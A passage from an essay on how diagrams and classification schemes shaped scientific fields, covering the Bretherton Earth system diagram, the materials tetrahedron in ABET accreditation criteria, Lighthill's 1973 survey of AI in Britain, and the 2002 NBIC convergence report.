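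The IGBP's adoption of the framework is well documented, and so is the missing input that led to the joint project. We can only infer that the IGBP studied land ecosystems because the diagram had a box for them. The workshop that first proposed the programme met in July 1983, four months before NASA appointed its committee, and already had the biosphere on its agenda. Bretherton's committee also drew many of its main conclusions from the IGBP's American planners. A project on land ecosystems would probably have come about without the diagram, which more likely contributed the expectation that ecologists would produce figures climate modellers could use.

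Steffen and colleagues report that global climate models increasingly include exchanges of energy and materials with living things, as the committee had planned. But plants affect how much sunlight the land reflects and how much water it returns to the air, so modellers had good reason to add them even without the committee's plan.

### Programmes and satellites

Mooney and colleagues reproduce a simplified version of the diagram from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, with the names of international programmes written on its parts. They call the figure "an important driving force" behind the design of later research programmes, but the dates only partly support this claim. Two of the three worked for programmes they discuss, so they knew the history at first hand and had a stake in it.

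| Programme | Place on the diagram | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| World Climate Research Programme | Physical climate system | 1980, before the diagram |
| IGBP | Biogeochemical cycles | Approved in 1986, launched in 1990 |
| International Human Dimensions Programme | Human activities | First version approved in 1990, refounded in 1996 |
| DIVERSITAS, on biodiversity | None | 1991 |

The climate programme began several years before the diagram was drawn, so the diagram cannot be the reason it exists. The diagram's boxes left out the loss of species from ecosystems, which DIVERSITAS studied. The IGBP studied what ecosystems do, such as taking up carbon.

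The committee's ideas also spread through its members. Berrien Moore III of the University of New Hampshire, one of the 16, was chairing the IGBP by 2001, when it and three other programmes declared that the Earth behaves as a single system. A former IGBP director, writing in Future Earth's *The Evolution of Earth System Science*, gives the programme much of the credit for making that view seem self-evident. If that is right, most scientists probably met the committee's ideas through the IGBP rather than in the committee's report.

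NASA had chosen the satellites' basic design before the diagram gave their instruments a scientific rationale. The committee's 1986 overview endorsed the Earth Observing System as NASA had already planned it, and acknowledged that other groups had studied and recommended the earlier missions on its list. Hansen complains that a handful of officials fixed the design before scientists could decide what most needed measuring. He and his colleagues nicknamed it Battlestar Galactica because it put about 20 instruments, some as large as cars, on each of two giant platforms. Hansen preferred small satellites and later proposed one of his own, so he is not a neutral witness, but the committee's overview supports his account of the timing.

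The diagram may have had more effect on research grants. In 1988 NASA invited proposals for interdisciplinary studies of global change as well as for instruments. Hansen's team won funding with a proposal to investigate the global cycles of carbon, energy and water, which he describes as the entire Bretherton diagram. At the first meeting of the funded teams, the organisers shortened the project's title on his name tag to "The Theory of Everything".

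Rivalry between agencies pushed in the same direction. According to *This far and no further*, a history of the White House committee on this research, NASA and two other agencies had started global change programmes and were competing for the lead. The president's science office created the committee in 1987 to coordinate them. Its strategy, the Committee on Earth Sciences' *Our Changing Planet*, went to Congress with the 1990 budget. OTA, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, later identified the Earth Observing System as the most expensive part of the resulting national programme. Public concern about the ozone layer and the climate was also rising, so the United States would very likely have spent heavily on global change whatever diagram its scientists had used.

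### Courses without new departments

The committee ended its 1988 report with an epilogue on education. In the early 1990s NASA and the Universities Space Research Association, a consortium of universities, began an Earth System Science Education programme to develop university courses. By then NASA had paid for the diagram, the satellites and the teaching. A university may have started a course with this support because it found the diagram convincing or mainly because it wanted the grant.

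According to Steffen and colleagues, universities kept their traditional faculties, although many around the world set up interdisciplinary programmes in Earth system science. This is close to what the committee had promised, whereas early cognitive scientists had wanted their own departments. The diagram's boxes would not have determined whom to hire anyway, since an ecologist, a soil scientist or a geographer might each claim terrestrial ecosystems as their subject.

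The committee's definition of the field is still used in teaching. An online textbook, *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, quotes the goal of Earth system science word for word from the 1986 overview. UTC's *How does Earth System Sciences (ESS) Evolve*, a set of notes from a French university of technology, lists the diagram as a milestone beside the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that living things regulate the global environment. Neither source shows that anyone organised a course around the diagram's boxes. The French notes open with a definition from Steffen and colleagues, so they may have taken the diagram from that article, as many readers took the hexagon from Gardner.

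Hansen considered training the weakest part of NASA's plan. He thought the agency should invest first in students and postdoctoral researchers, as it had in the early years of space science, and he complained in 1989 that hardware was taking too much of the money. Dixon Butler, the scientist in charge of the Earth Observing System at NASA headquarters, replied that he would set aside 0.25% of the hardware budget for students and postdocs. The whole programme was estimated to cost $50 billion over 30 years, so this would have been no more than about $4 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly what the Sloan Foundation had spent each year on cognitive science. The offer evidently did not satisfy Hansen, who went on lobbying senators for a national fellowship scheme.

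### People in a single box

The diagram puts everything that people do into one box. As Steffen and colleagues describe it, people affect the rest of the system through carbon dioxide, pollutants and changes in land use, and feel the impacts in return. But nothing inside the box calculates how they respond. Suppose that a warmer climate ruins harvests in one region, farmers move and clear forest elsewhere, and the clearing releases more carbon dioxide. The diagram includes both the ruined harvests and the clearing, but the modeller has to set the amount of clearing before the calculation starts.

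The committee deliberately treated human activities as outside the major feedback loop, and wrote in 1988 that this had "major advantages". It added that others would have to work out what the predicted changes meant for farming, water supplies and coastal towns. Economic, social and political questions lay outside its mandate and its members' expertise, and it expected a separate programme to take them up.

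It did not spell out the advantages, but they are fairly clear if the diagram is a plan for computation. A modeller can run the same program with two fossil-fuel scenarios and attribute the difference in climate to the difference in fuel use. A program that also had to predict fuel use would need to predict politics, and errors in those predictions would spread through the whole calculation. Scenarios also leave the choice to the people who will make it. The committee wanted to compare the effects of current activities with those that might follow if the world's peoples "resolved to guide, rather than simply experience" the planet's future.

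This is a good defence of a computer program but a poor reason to leave social scientists out of a research programme, as the IGBP did at first. Its streamlined version of the diagram omitted the human drivers. However, Mooney and colleagues trace the exclusion of social scientists to a 1984 symposium in Ottawa, whose organisers thought that bringing physical scientists and biologists together was hard enough. That was two years before the committee published its overview, so the diagram did not cause the exclusion, though it may have made it seem natural. Delegates in Ottawa seem to have backed the programme largely because of a dramatic talk on human impacts by the geochemist William Fyfe. The geographer Robert Kates pointed out at the time how few social scientists were present. He blamed a lack of mutual respect and differences in how natural and social scientists reward work.

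Social scientists in a working group under William Kuhn drew their own map, the Social Process Diagram. It connected population, economic systems, production, politics and human behaviour, and reduced global environmental change to a small box at the side. The diagram was meant for the first human dimensions programme, which soon failed. The programme had little money, a weak sponsor and competing offices in Barcelona and Geneva. It recovered in 1996, after the geographer Eckart Ehlers found it funds and a base in Bonn and its research priorities were cut from seven to three. This history fits Frickel and Gross's emphasis on resources.

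Complaints about the imbalance continued. In Social Science Space's *Adding people to the climate change equation* (2012), a researcher said that social scientists had struggled to find partners in the big programmes, where the natural sciences received far more funding. EnviroSociety's *The “Three Cultures” Problem in Global Change Research* (2015) objected that even calls for integration tended to include subjects such as economics and management but leave out the humanities. The IGBP had already formally changed its position in a 2004 synthesis, which defined the Earth system to include human processes alongside physical, chemical and biological ones.

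Steffen and colleagues redrew the 1986 diagram in 2020. Their version adds an "anthroposphere", a human part of the system with production and consumption at its core, both influenced by culture, values, institutions and knowledge. People act on the other parts of the system and react to them. The new diagram is more complete but harder to turn into a computer model. The 1986 arrows carried quantities such as heat and wind, but it is not obvious what number should pass from "values" to "consumption". Steffen and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say whether large computer models can include such things.

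In 2020 the most detailed climate models still treated people as an outside force, much as Bretherton's committee had. Economists and climate scientists had built integrated assessment models, which join an economic model to a simplified climate model and can be used to compare the costs of different policies. Researchers usually ran the two kinds of model in sequence, feeding an emissions scenario from the economic one into the detailed climate model. An early exception at MIT linked an economic model directly to a detailed climate model. By 2024, *Reflections on the past and future of whole Earth system science*, a tribute to Steffen, described leading research on fully coupled models that integrate tipping points "and even human dynamics".

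## How four terms for materials science entered accreditation rules

The materials tetrahedron is a map of materials science whose four corners stand for structure, properties, processing and performance. ABET, a federation of professional societies that accredits engineering degrees in the United States and elsewhere, requires materials programmes to teach all four and to employ staff who know about them. Cognitive science never even agreed on a core curriculum, so comparing the two fields is a useful way to test whether a map influences a field more once it becomes part of accreditation rules.

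### From a bar of steel to a diagram

The hardening of steel illustrates the four terms. A toolmaker heats a bar of high-carbon steel to about 800°C and plunges it into water (processing). Carbon atoms dissolved in the hot iron have no time to separate out, and they distort the crystals around them (structure). The steel is now very hard but brittle (properties), so it would make a good file but a dangerous hammer (performance). If the toolmaker lets the same bar cool slowly instead, its chemical composition is the same, but the carbon separates into thin layers of iron carbide, and the steel is much softer and easier to cut.

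The figure comes from the National Research Council's *Materials Science and Engineering for the 1990s* (1989), a report by a committee of the US national academies. Its corners have slightly fuller labels: structure and composition, properties, synthesis and processing, and performance. The figure is a tetrahedron, so its edges connect all six pairs of corners. Having chosen that shape, the materials committee did not need to decide which pairs to connect, whereas the Sloan committee had to decide which pairs of disciplines to connect.

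The committee credited the approach to metallurgists, who began using it around 1900 as they worked out how the structure of metals affects their properties and performance. The metallurgists recognised the importance of processing later. An earlier academies report, the National Research Council's *Materials and Man's Needs* (1974), had defined the field in five terms, as knowledge that relates the composition, structure and processing of materials to their properties and uses. Its frontispiece showed a different scheme, a "materials cycle" from ores and other raw substances through products to waste or recycling.

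The 1989 committee's main change was to give processing equal rank. *Academies Release Long-Awaited MS&E Study Report* (MRS Bulletin, 1989) called processing the "neglected fourth element" and suggested that the tetrahedron might become the field's logo. The committee had surveyed eight industries and found that American research on processing was seriously weak, which it thought was hurting the country's ability to compete. A vice-chairman of one of its panels told the magazine he hoped the report would help reverse a decade of falling federal support. Giving processing equal rank was therefore partly a way to argue for funding, as Miller's list of six disciplines had been.

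More than 100 scientists and engineers took part in the study, and their instructions were to present "a unified view" of the field. But James Langer, who chaired the panel on research opportunities, told the magazine that the field's strength lay more in its diversity and that he did not want "anything like a unified discipline".

### A common language for metallurgists and their new colleagues

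University departments had a practical use for a unified view. In 1970 fewer than half of the departments that awarded materials degrees had "materials" in their names, and by 1989 more than 80% did, according to the National Research Council. Their staff had changed much less. Of roughly 1,000 professors, about 70% worked mainly on metals, 12% on ceramics, 9% on polymers and 9% on semiconducting, magnetic or optical materials.

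The committee recommended a sequence on the processing, structure, properties and performance of all materials. A department of this kind could easily have taught separate courses on metals, ceramics and polymers, much as most cognitive science programmes required one course from each discipline, but the committee warned that students could not be expected to combine such courses for themselves. None of the tetrahedron's four corners belonged to an existing department, unlike those of the cognitive science hexagon. A ceramicist and a metallurgist can both teach part of a course on how structure affects strength without giving up their own material.

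The arrangement suited metallurgists particularly well. They held most of the posts, and the four terms extended their way of working to the materials other specialists studied.

Many of the metals specialists were close to retirement, and the committee also urged departments to use the vacancies to hire a balanced staff with interests in more than one class of material.

### What the criteria require

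ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), for reviews in 2026–27, cover programmes with words such as "materials", "metallurgical", "ceramics", "glass", "polymer" or "biomaterials" in their titles. The curriculum must include topics that "underlie the four major elements of the field", which ABET lists as structure, properties, processing and performance, for the materials that the programme's title implies. It must also include selecting and designing materials or processes, and applying experimental, statistical and computational methods. Under a separate clause, faculty expertise "must encompass the four major elements of the field".

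The clause on materials faculty is unusual because it applies the four terms to the staff as a whole. For mechanical engineering, ABET asks only that professors who teach upper-level professional courses keep up to date in their specialties. For mining, it asks that those who teach certain subjects have suitable qualifications.

But ABET adopted the 1989 committee's four terms without its advice on hiring, so the clause does not require the balance the committee wanted. A department of metallurgists could satisfy it if some study how metals solidify, others crystal structure, and others strength and failure in service. If the degree is in metallurgical engineering, the clause would give such a department no reason to hire anyone who works on polymers.

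The four elements were in the criteria by May 2013, when TMS (the Minerals, Metals & Materials Society), the lead society for these programmes, last revised a document that reproduces an earlier, longer version of the criteria. They may have entered around 2000, when ABET began judging programmes by what their graduates can do. The present wording was in force by 2020, when TMS's *2020 Materials White Paper on Design* quoted it.

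| Text | Terms | What people should do with them |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1974 | Composition, structure, processing, properties, uses | Relate the first three to the last two |
| National Research Council, 1989 | Structure and composition, properties, synthesis and processing, performance | Centre degrees on the four and on the relationships among them |
| TMS, 2013 | Structure, properties, processing, performance | Prepare graduates to integrate their understanding of the four and apply it to selection and design |
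| ABET, 2026–27 | The same four | Include topics that underlie the four |

The wording of the criteria probably comes from the 1989 report, directly or through textbooks. The report refers to the "four basic elements of the field" and ABET to the "four major elements of the field". In materials science, "element" normally means a chemical element such as iron or carbon, so two committees are unlikely to have chosen the word independently.

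Between 2013 and 2020, ABET dropped the requirement to integrate the four elements. The 1989 committee had stressed that the relationships among the elements mattered as much as the elements themselves, and the steel example depends on those relationships. The present wording still requires all four, but a programme could comply with this clause by teaching processing in one course and properties in another, without relating the two.

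### What reviewers look for

Universities apply for accreditation voluntarily. ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027* requires a full review at least every six years. By 1 July of the review year, the programme submits a self-study report explaining how it meets each criterion. A team visits in the autumn, usually for three days. Its members interview staff and students, inspect laboratories and graded work, and check that the curriculum covers the topics in the criteria.

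Reviewers for materials programmes normally come from the field. TMS requires its reviewers to have practised or taught metallurgical or materials engineering within the previous six years. They must also attend a session on the materials criteria and accompany an experienced reviewer on a visit before judging a programme themselves.

Reviewers can report three kinds of shortcoming. A deficiency means the programme does not meet a criterion. A weakness means it meets one, but not firmly enough to protect its quality, and a concern means it meets one now but might not in future. The university has 30 days to respond to the draft findings, and ABET's engineering commission votes the following July.

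A programme with no deficiencies or weaknesses has its next review in six years. One with a weakness normally has to show improvement within two years. An accredited programme with a deficiency receives a "show cause" decision and has 60 days to tell its students and staff the reasons and what it plans to do. ABET cannot issue this decision twice in a row for the same deficiency, so a programme that does not correct the problem is likely to lose its accreditation. A programme that loses accreditation can appeal, but it must notify students and remove the claim of accreditation from its publications.

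The loss would matter more to some graduates than to others. Most US licensing authorities require engineers to hold an ABET-accredited degree, as Jeff Fergus of Auburn University, a former chair of the engineering commission, explained in *What is ABET accreditation and how materials programs can easily succeed*, an episode of the materials education podcast Undercooled. Many materials engineers never need a licence, but a consultant who investigates why parts fail usually does. Some employers also require or prefer an accredited degree.

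If a materials department's only expert on processing retires and nobody else can cover the subject, the head of department can tell the dean that the next review may find a deficiency. When a cognitive science programme lost its only linguist, its director had no such argument. It is hard to know how often materials departments use this argument, because ABET keeps its correspondence with universities confidential and publishes only whether a programme is accredited. Fergus said that programmes resolve most of the shortcomings reviewers find.

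### Rule or record

Much of what the criteria require was common before anyone wrote it down. In 1989 the National Research Council reported that materials departments were "increasingly emphasizing" the four elements in undergraduate teaching. Its committee had been asked for a unified view, so it had some reason to see departments converging. The supplementary volumes to the National Academy of Sciences' *Materials and Man's Needs*, published in 1975, list the departments that changed their titles between 1964 and 1970, so departments had begun to reorganise long before either report. *Exploiting New Materials Technologies for Competitive Advantage* connects the new multidisciplinary departments with the 1974 report and with interdisciplinary laboratories that ARPA, the US defence research agency, began to fund in the early 1960s.

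Processing is the exception. The 1989 committee thought universities had neglected it more than any other element, and found no intermediate textbook that covered it broadly. People had not agreed on the curriculum as a whole either. *The Emerging Undergraduate Curricula in Materials Science and Engineering*, written the year after the committee's report, credits the report with reviving the debate about undergraduate degrees. *Identity of and Need for Undergraduate Materials Science and Engineering Education* said that employers and universities still did not agree on which courses define a materials engineer. If the criteria changed anything, they most likely changed the teaching and hiring of processing specialists. Testing this would require course catalogues and staff lists from before and after the rule.

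Textbooks could have spread the map without ABET's help. The American Chemical Society's *A Materials Science Companion* (1993), a book for chemistry teachers, reproduced the tetrahedron four years after the report. Accreditation of materials engineering gave those teachers no reason to use the tetrahedron. Slides for a later American textbook (Brooks/Cole, 2003) apply the figure to ceramic superconductors, and an Iraqi university of technology has put them online for its students.

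The people who run accreditation do not describe the rule as a force for change. One of the podcast's hosts, who has prepared his own university's reviews, said that a good programme should find the criteria trivial to meet. He also said that ABET has no curricular mandates beyond minimum amounts of mathematics, science and engineering. That overlooks the materials criteria, which suggests that the four elements are so familiar to him that he no longer notices they are required. In *Satisfying ABET Along the Way*, an abstract for a TMS meeting, Polasik (2026) attributes most difficulties with accreditation to misunderstanding the criteria rather than to a lack of effort.

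This is to be expected, given how the rule is made. The member societies propose the criteria and choose the reviewers, drawing both from the departments and companies that the rule affects, so a society is unlikely to impose a map whose criteria its own members' departments would fail.

Some departments emphasize the four elements more than accreditation requires. None of ABET's seven general student outcomes refers to the tetrahedron. On its *ABET Accreditation* page, Rutgers adds its own outcome, an understanding of the principles "underlying and connecting" the four elements, which restores the integration that ABET dropped. Georgia Tech hopes its graduates will build on the "process-structure-properties-performance paradigm" throughout their careers.

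### Hong Kong and Bangladesh

The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers offers a rough comparison from outside the United States, since it regulates the same subject without the four headings. It recommends 160 contact hours in core areas and another 60 in at least two of nine further areas (HKIE, 2025). The core includes 40 hours of introductory materials engineering, which covers atomic structure, mechanical properties and phase diagrams, and 30 hours on the mechanics of solids. Much of this would fit under "structure" and "properties", so students can learn similar material under a rule that lists subjects. Hong Kong's lecturers may well use the tetrahedron anyway, because they have access to the same textbooks.

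In Bangladesh, the criteria of BAETE, the country's accreditation board for engineering, require graduates to integrate their understanding of the "four major elements of the field". They also refer to the materials systems "implied by the program modifier", where "program modifier" is ABET jargon for the descriptive word in a degree's title. Both phrases appear in the older American criteria that TMS reproduced, and the shared jargon makes copying almost certain. Bangladeshi programmes must therefore meet a requirement that American specialists wrote and that ABET has since relaxed. Here the criteria can hardly have been a record of what local departments already taught, although those departments may have been teaching the four elements anyway.

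### Characterisation, computation and data

Many versions of the tetrahedron now have a fifth term, characterisation, in the middle. Characterisation means measuring a material's structure and properties, for example with an electron microscope. The position makes sense because researchers need these measurements to connect any two of the corners.

The 1989 committee had considered a similar question. It called for more work on instruments and computer modelling, but described both as ways to make progress in the four elements, not as additional corners. Langer told MRS Bulletin that his panel had heard repeatedly from industry that computers gave the United States its best chance of regaining the lead in processing.

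ABET has kept the committee's division. Experimental, statistical and computational methods still appear in a separate clause, as in 2013, and the clause on faculty does not mention them. To comply, a department therefore needs expertise in processing, but it does not need a specialist in computer simulation as long as its students learn to apply computational methods. The materials criteria do not mention data as a separate subject. ABET's proposed changes for 2027–28 cover its general curriculum rules and its criteria for chemical and environmental engineering, but not its criteria for materials.

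## When a map closes a field or fails to create one

Cognitive science, Earth system science and materials science all exist today, so studying only their maps would bias the account toward success. Two reports whose fields fared worse help to correct for this. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill divided artificial intelligence into three parts and concluded that they did not form a coherent field. In 2002 two officials of the US National Science Foundation joined four large areas of research in one figure and predicted that they would merge, but no discipline comparable to the three above appeared.

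### Lighthill's three categories

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh were also pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online edition of the survey and the replies to it. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and had never worked on AI. He described the survey as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and correspondence.

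The historian Jon Agar, who went through Lighthill's papers, reports in *What is science for?* (2020) that Lighthill charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, and that the council had given him a preliminary steer on the direction of his apparently independent report.

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Closest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
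| A, advanced automation | To replace people with machines for specific tasks | Reading handwriting, translation, assembling products, proving theorems | Control engineering, computer science |
| C, computer-based study of the central nervous system | To build models that researchers can compare with experimental data | Models of the cerebellar cortex, visual memory, language use | Neurobiology, psychology |
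| B, the bridge, or "building robots" | To supply ideas to the other two and link them | Hand-eye machines, chess programs, programs that stack imaginary blocks | None of its own |

He thought that automation and the study of the nervous system had less in common with each other than with their neighbouring fields. If they were the whole of AI, he wrote, they would deserve "completely separate treatment" in research support and departmental organisation. The case for a single field therefore depended on the bridge between them. Few mapmakers have linked a diagram of a field so directly to grants and departments.

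Lighthill judged that the bridge had failed, and blamed this mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. A problem with ten choices at every step has a million routes through six steps and a trillion through twelve. Programs coped only when programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of one subject, such as how to tell a strong chess position from a weak one. Even then, the best chess programs played only as well as English county club players. Robots that coordinated a camera with a mechanical hand were harder to build than anyone had expected, and a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever". AI systems have since proved many of his technical forecasts wrong, but his argument also depended on how he had drawn the categories.

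### How the classification carried the verdict

Lighthill gave automation and the study of the nervous system their own aims, but justified the bridge between them mainly by what it contributed to those two fields. He also defined a robot as a device or program that mimics human functions without replacing people in any useful work. A robot that assembled engines would therefore count as automation, and a program that explained how people understand sentences would count as psychology, so only work that had not yet proved useful to either field remained in the bridge.

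Lighthill's treatment of Terry Winograd's work shows how this worked in practice. At MIT, Winograd had written a program that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired the program, agreed that it could properly be called a robot, and knew that it had restored some researchers' faith in AI as a unified subject. But he decided that its main contribution was to the study of human language, and he did not change his opinion of the bridge.

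He predicted that AI would split over the next 25 years. Work on practical robots would become part of automation, and work on robots as models of human thought would become part of psychology and neurobiology. His definitions made this almost inevitable, because any robot that proved useful would no longer count as part of the bridge category.

The verdict was only partly circular, since progress with chess and hand-eye machines really was slow, and many people in AI admitted their disappointment to Lighthill. But he found disappointment in all three categories. He treated it as normal scientific difficulty in two of them, and as a reason to doubt that the field existed only in the bridge category.

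Lighthill's layout probably derived from one by Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh. Michie had surveyed British computing for the same council in 1964 and drawn the subject as a dumbbell, with "Advanced Computer Science and Automation" at one end and "Computer-based CNS Research" (CNS stands for central nervous system) at the other. He put a question mark on the bar between them and called it a bridge, or channel of communication. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have drawn on this picture, directly or indirectly, and the shared wording makes that convincing. Lighthill assigned robots to the bridge, whose contents Michie had left open, and then asked whether the robots justified it.

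### Five replies and a new name

The council published the survey in 1973 with comments from four scientists, and John McCarthy reviewed the collection the following year.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, kept the letter B but made it stand for basic research. He argued that its aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are economical or used by any animal. He said that most of the new concepts had spread from this work and that young researchers trained in it, so automation and psychology would suffer if it lost support. He also defended robots as a check on researchers' assumptions, because people had not realised how messy most visual information is until they tried to make machines see real objects.

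Sutherland thought poorly of British AI, however. He judged much of it to be about seven years behind the leading American laboratories and advised against spending a large sum immediately. He wanted to support promising individuals over five to seven years, and suggested a panel that would fund AI, formal linguistics and the psychology of cognition together. His proposal was close to a cognitive science programme, and came several years before the Sloan Foundation's.

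Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He argued that many of the programming ideas credited to AI were older or came from elsewhere. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities, too indefinite for anyone to have a coherent policy about. But he warned that condemning everything under the label would be disastrous, because it would penalise good work on making computers do complicated things.

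Christopher Longuet-Higgins had come to Edinburgh to use computers to study the mind. He welcomed Lighthill's question about which sciences AI would enrich, and answered that it would enrich all those concerned with human thought and perception. He grouped these "cognitive sciences" under four headings:

- mathematical, including logic and the theory of programming languages
- linguistic
- psychological
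- physiological, including the study of the sense organs and the brain.

He then suggested that the singular "cognitive science" might be better, because none of these subjects could ultimately be viewed in isolation. His one stated disagreement with Lighthill was that the survey gave more weight to the brain's hardware than to its software.

His list omits anthropology and philosophy, which are both in the 1978 hexagon, and it divides knowledge by type more than by university department. There is no sign that the Sloan committee used it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of his doctoral students, joined the Sloan-funded group in San Diego, but researchers there were already using the name.

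Michie objected that nobody would call building wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of birds. The bridge is aerodynamics, and wind tunnels are equipment for testing it. He saw robots as equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that was still at a primitive stage. Although he rejected Lighthill's verdict, he accepted much of the administrative division that went with it, proposing that the council's Engineering Board fund the AI work nearest to automation and its Science Board the work nearest to psychology.

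In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), McCarthy made the most fundamental objection, which was that the three categories had no place for studying the structure of information and of problem solving independently of both applications and living things. He thought this is, or should be, AI researchers' main scientific activity. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Twelve years later, McCarthy made nearly the same complaint about Gardner's account of cognitive science, although Gardner's map was friendly and the earlier one was hostile.

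The replies also suggest that the categories were hard to apply. Michie noted that Lighthill had put computer chess under robots but parcel-packing under automation. McCarthy thought Lighthill had put chess under automation, though Lighthill's text discusses it at length under robots. Sutherland could not tell which researchers were supposed to belong to the bridge, and pointed out that this mattered a great deal if the council was going to fund one category rather than another.

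### Four academic staff

The usual account is that the survey brought on an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and low confidence. Jim Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department for nearly two decades, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the survey provoked a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among Britain's academic establishment, which lasted for a decade. Chilton Computing gives much the same account in almost identical sentences, so the two should count as one source. Neither compares grants before and after 1973.

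According to Howe, Edinburgh's founders disagreed from the start about the nature and aims of AI. Michie wanted principles for designing intelligent robots, whereas Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory wanted to understand the mind. Gregory left in 1970, and the university split the department into semi-independent groups. When the council heard about the discord, it invited Lighthill to review the field. The founders' quarrel thus predated his survey and followed the same division between automation and the nervous system. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, adds that AI's publicity and its emphasis on research had annoyed other departments with heavy teaching loads.

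In 1974, the year after Lighthill questioned in his survey whether artificial intelligence was a coherent field, Edinburgh reorganised its work in the field on a university committee's recommendation. Michie got a separate research unit, Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex, and most of the rest became a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. The earlier groups had taught only graduate students, but the new department opened an undergraduate course in 1974–75 and a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. Its staff had to work out the syllabuses from their own research.

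It remained small, with only four academic staff by 1979, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), which describes the years after the survey as lean ones for AI in Britain. Some of the loss was a transfer, however, since two leading theorists moved to Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979. Research also continued, and by 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had written a compiler for the programming language Prolog that ran on the DECsystem-10, the type of computer that Michie and Sutherland had said British researchers needed.

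In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had done Edinburgh good by creating an atmosphere in which the university could move Michie "to the sidelines" and let the main work in AI flourish. He was defending his own record, but the letter suggests that such a report can matter even if its categories do not, because it can give administrators an occasion to settle a dispute they already wanted to end.

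*There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh, argues that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s rather than suffering a general collapse. According to a summary of his research by the podcast network TWiT, membership, conference attendance and the number of countries involved all rose, but the elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost some of their easy government money.

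Haigh's evidence is international, so it doesn't rule out a severe decline in Britain, but it does allow a rough comparison. The American laboratories also had a difficult decade, although they did not depend on the Science Research Council, so part of the British decline might have happened without Lighthill's survey. The survey most likely deepened the decline, because Britain had few AI groups and one main funder.

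### Returning under another name

Confidence returned when Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer programme. The British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a collaboration between companies, universities and government on information technology. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Creating an innovation ecosystem for AI* puts its size at £350 million. AI was one part of it, alongside areas such as software engineering and microelectronics. The research council spent £6 million on the whole programme in 1984–85 and had a budget of £11.4 million for it the following year, according to Hansard (1985), the record of Parliament.

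AI entered the programme as "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) explains that leading AI academics had invented this name by 1981 to avoid the taint of Lighthill's review. They divided the field into areas that included vision, speech and natural language. Lighthill had listed scene analysis and the use of natural language among the functions that robots in his bridge category mimicked. His critics thus drew a new map in which much of the work he had condemned appeared as useful technology.

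Needham helped bring AI back, though he disliked the label. In October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI. Their recommendations included significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill wrote back to complain of people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry.

Howe reports that Edinburgh's department grew from four academic staff to 15. It started a joint degree with computer science and a master's degree in knowledge-based systems, which for many years produced 40 to 50 graduates a year. In an official evaluation, the consultant Erik Arnold judged the programme a big success in reviving AI nationally. *Contemporary Cybernetics*, a journal column that summarises the evaluation, says that when the Japanese programme appeared, the country had very few scientists and probably only one university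 department able to do such work. The column attributes the earlier loss of momentum to "various reasons", not to Lighthill alone.

In 1969 Longuet-Higgins had founded Edinburgh's School of Epistemics, which brought together people interested in the mind. In 1985 it became the Centre for Cognitive Science, using the name he preferred for the field. In 1998 the university merged its departments of AI, cognitive science and computer science into a School of Informatics, so the subjects that Lighthill expected to drift apart ended up in one organisation.

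### Four technologies in one figure

The US report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), had far more enthusiastic editors. Mihail Roco, an engineer, advised the NSF on nanotechnology and had helped to create the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. William Bainbridge was a sociologist at the NSF. The report grew out of a December 2001 workshop sponsored by the NSF and the Department of Commerce.

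Roco and Bainbridge's figure joined nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). They argued that scientists could increasingly understand and control matter at the scale of nanometres, the scale of the building blocks of both living and non-living things. Engineers might then combine the four areas in inventions such as direct links between brains and computers. They recommended changes to education and a national research priority on converging technologies to enhance human performance. They even suggested that the century could end in world peace and universal prosperity.

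Cognitive science was now one corner of someone else's map, as neuroscience had been in 1978. It was an odd choice, since cognitive scientists still disagreed about whether theirs was a single field.

Most funding continued to go to the separate areas. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology, which already had a programme, participating agencies and supporters, but it did not create a comparable programme for the four areas together. Further conferences and edited books followed. In 2004 a European Commission expert group, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as its rapporteur, proposed an alternative that would include the social sciences and humanities and organise research around agreed social goals, without the American emphasis on enhancing people.

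Russia adopted the map most literally. In 2009 the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology opened a faculty named after all four areas, in partnership with the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre. The grouping is unusual, so the American report is a likely source. But NBIC did not become a standard department or degree elsewhere. When the NSF made "convergence research" one of its priorities in 2016, it meant deep integration across disciplines to solve a particular problem and did not require these four areas.

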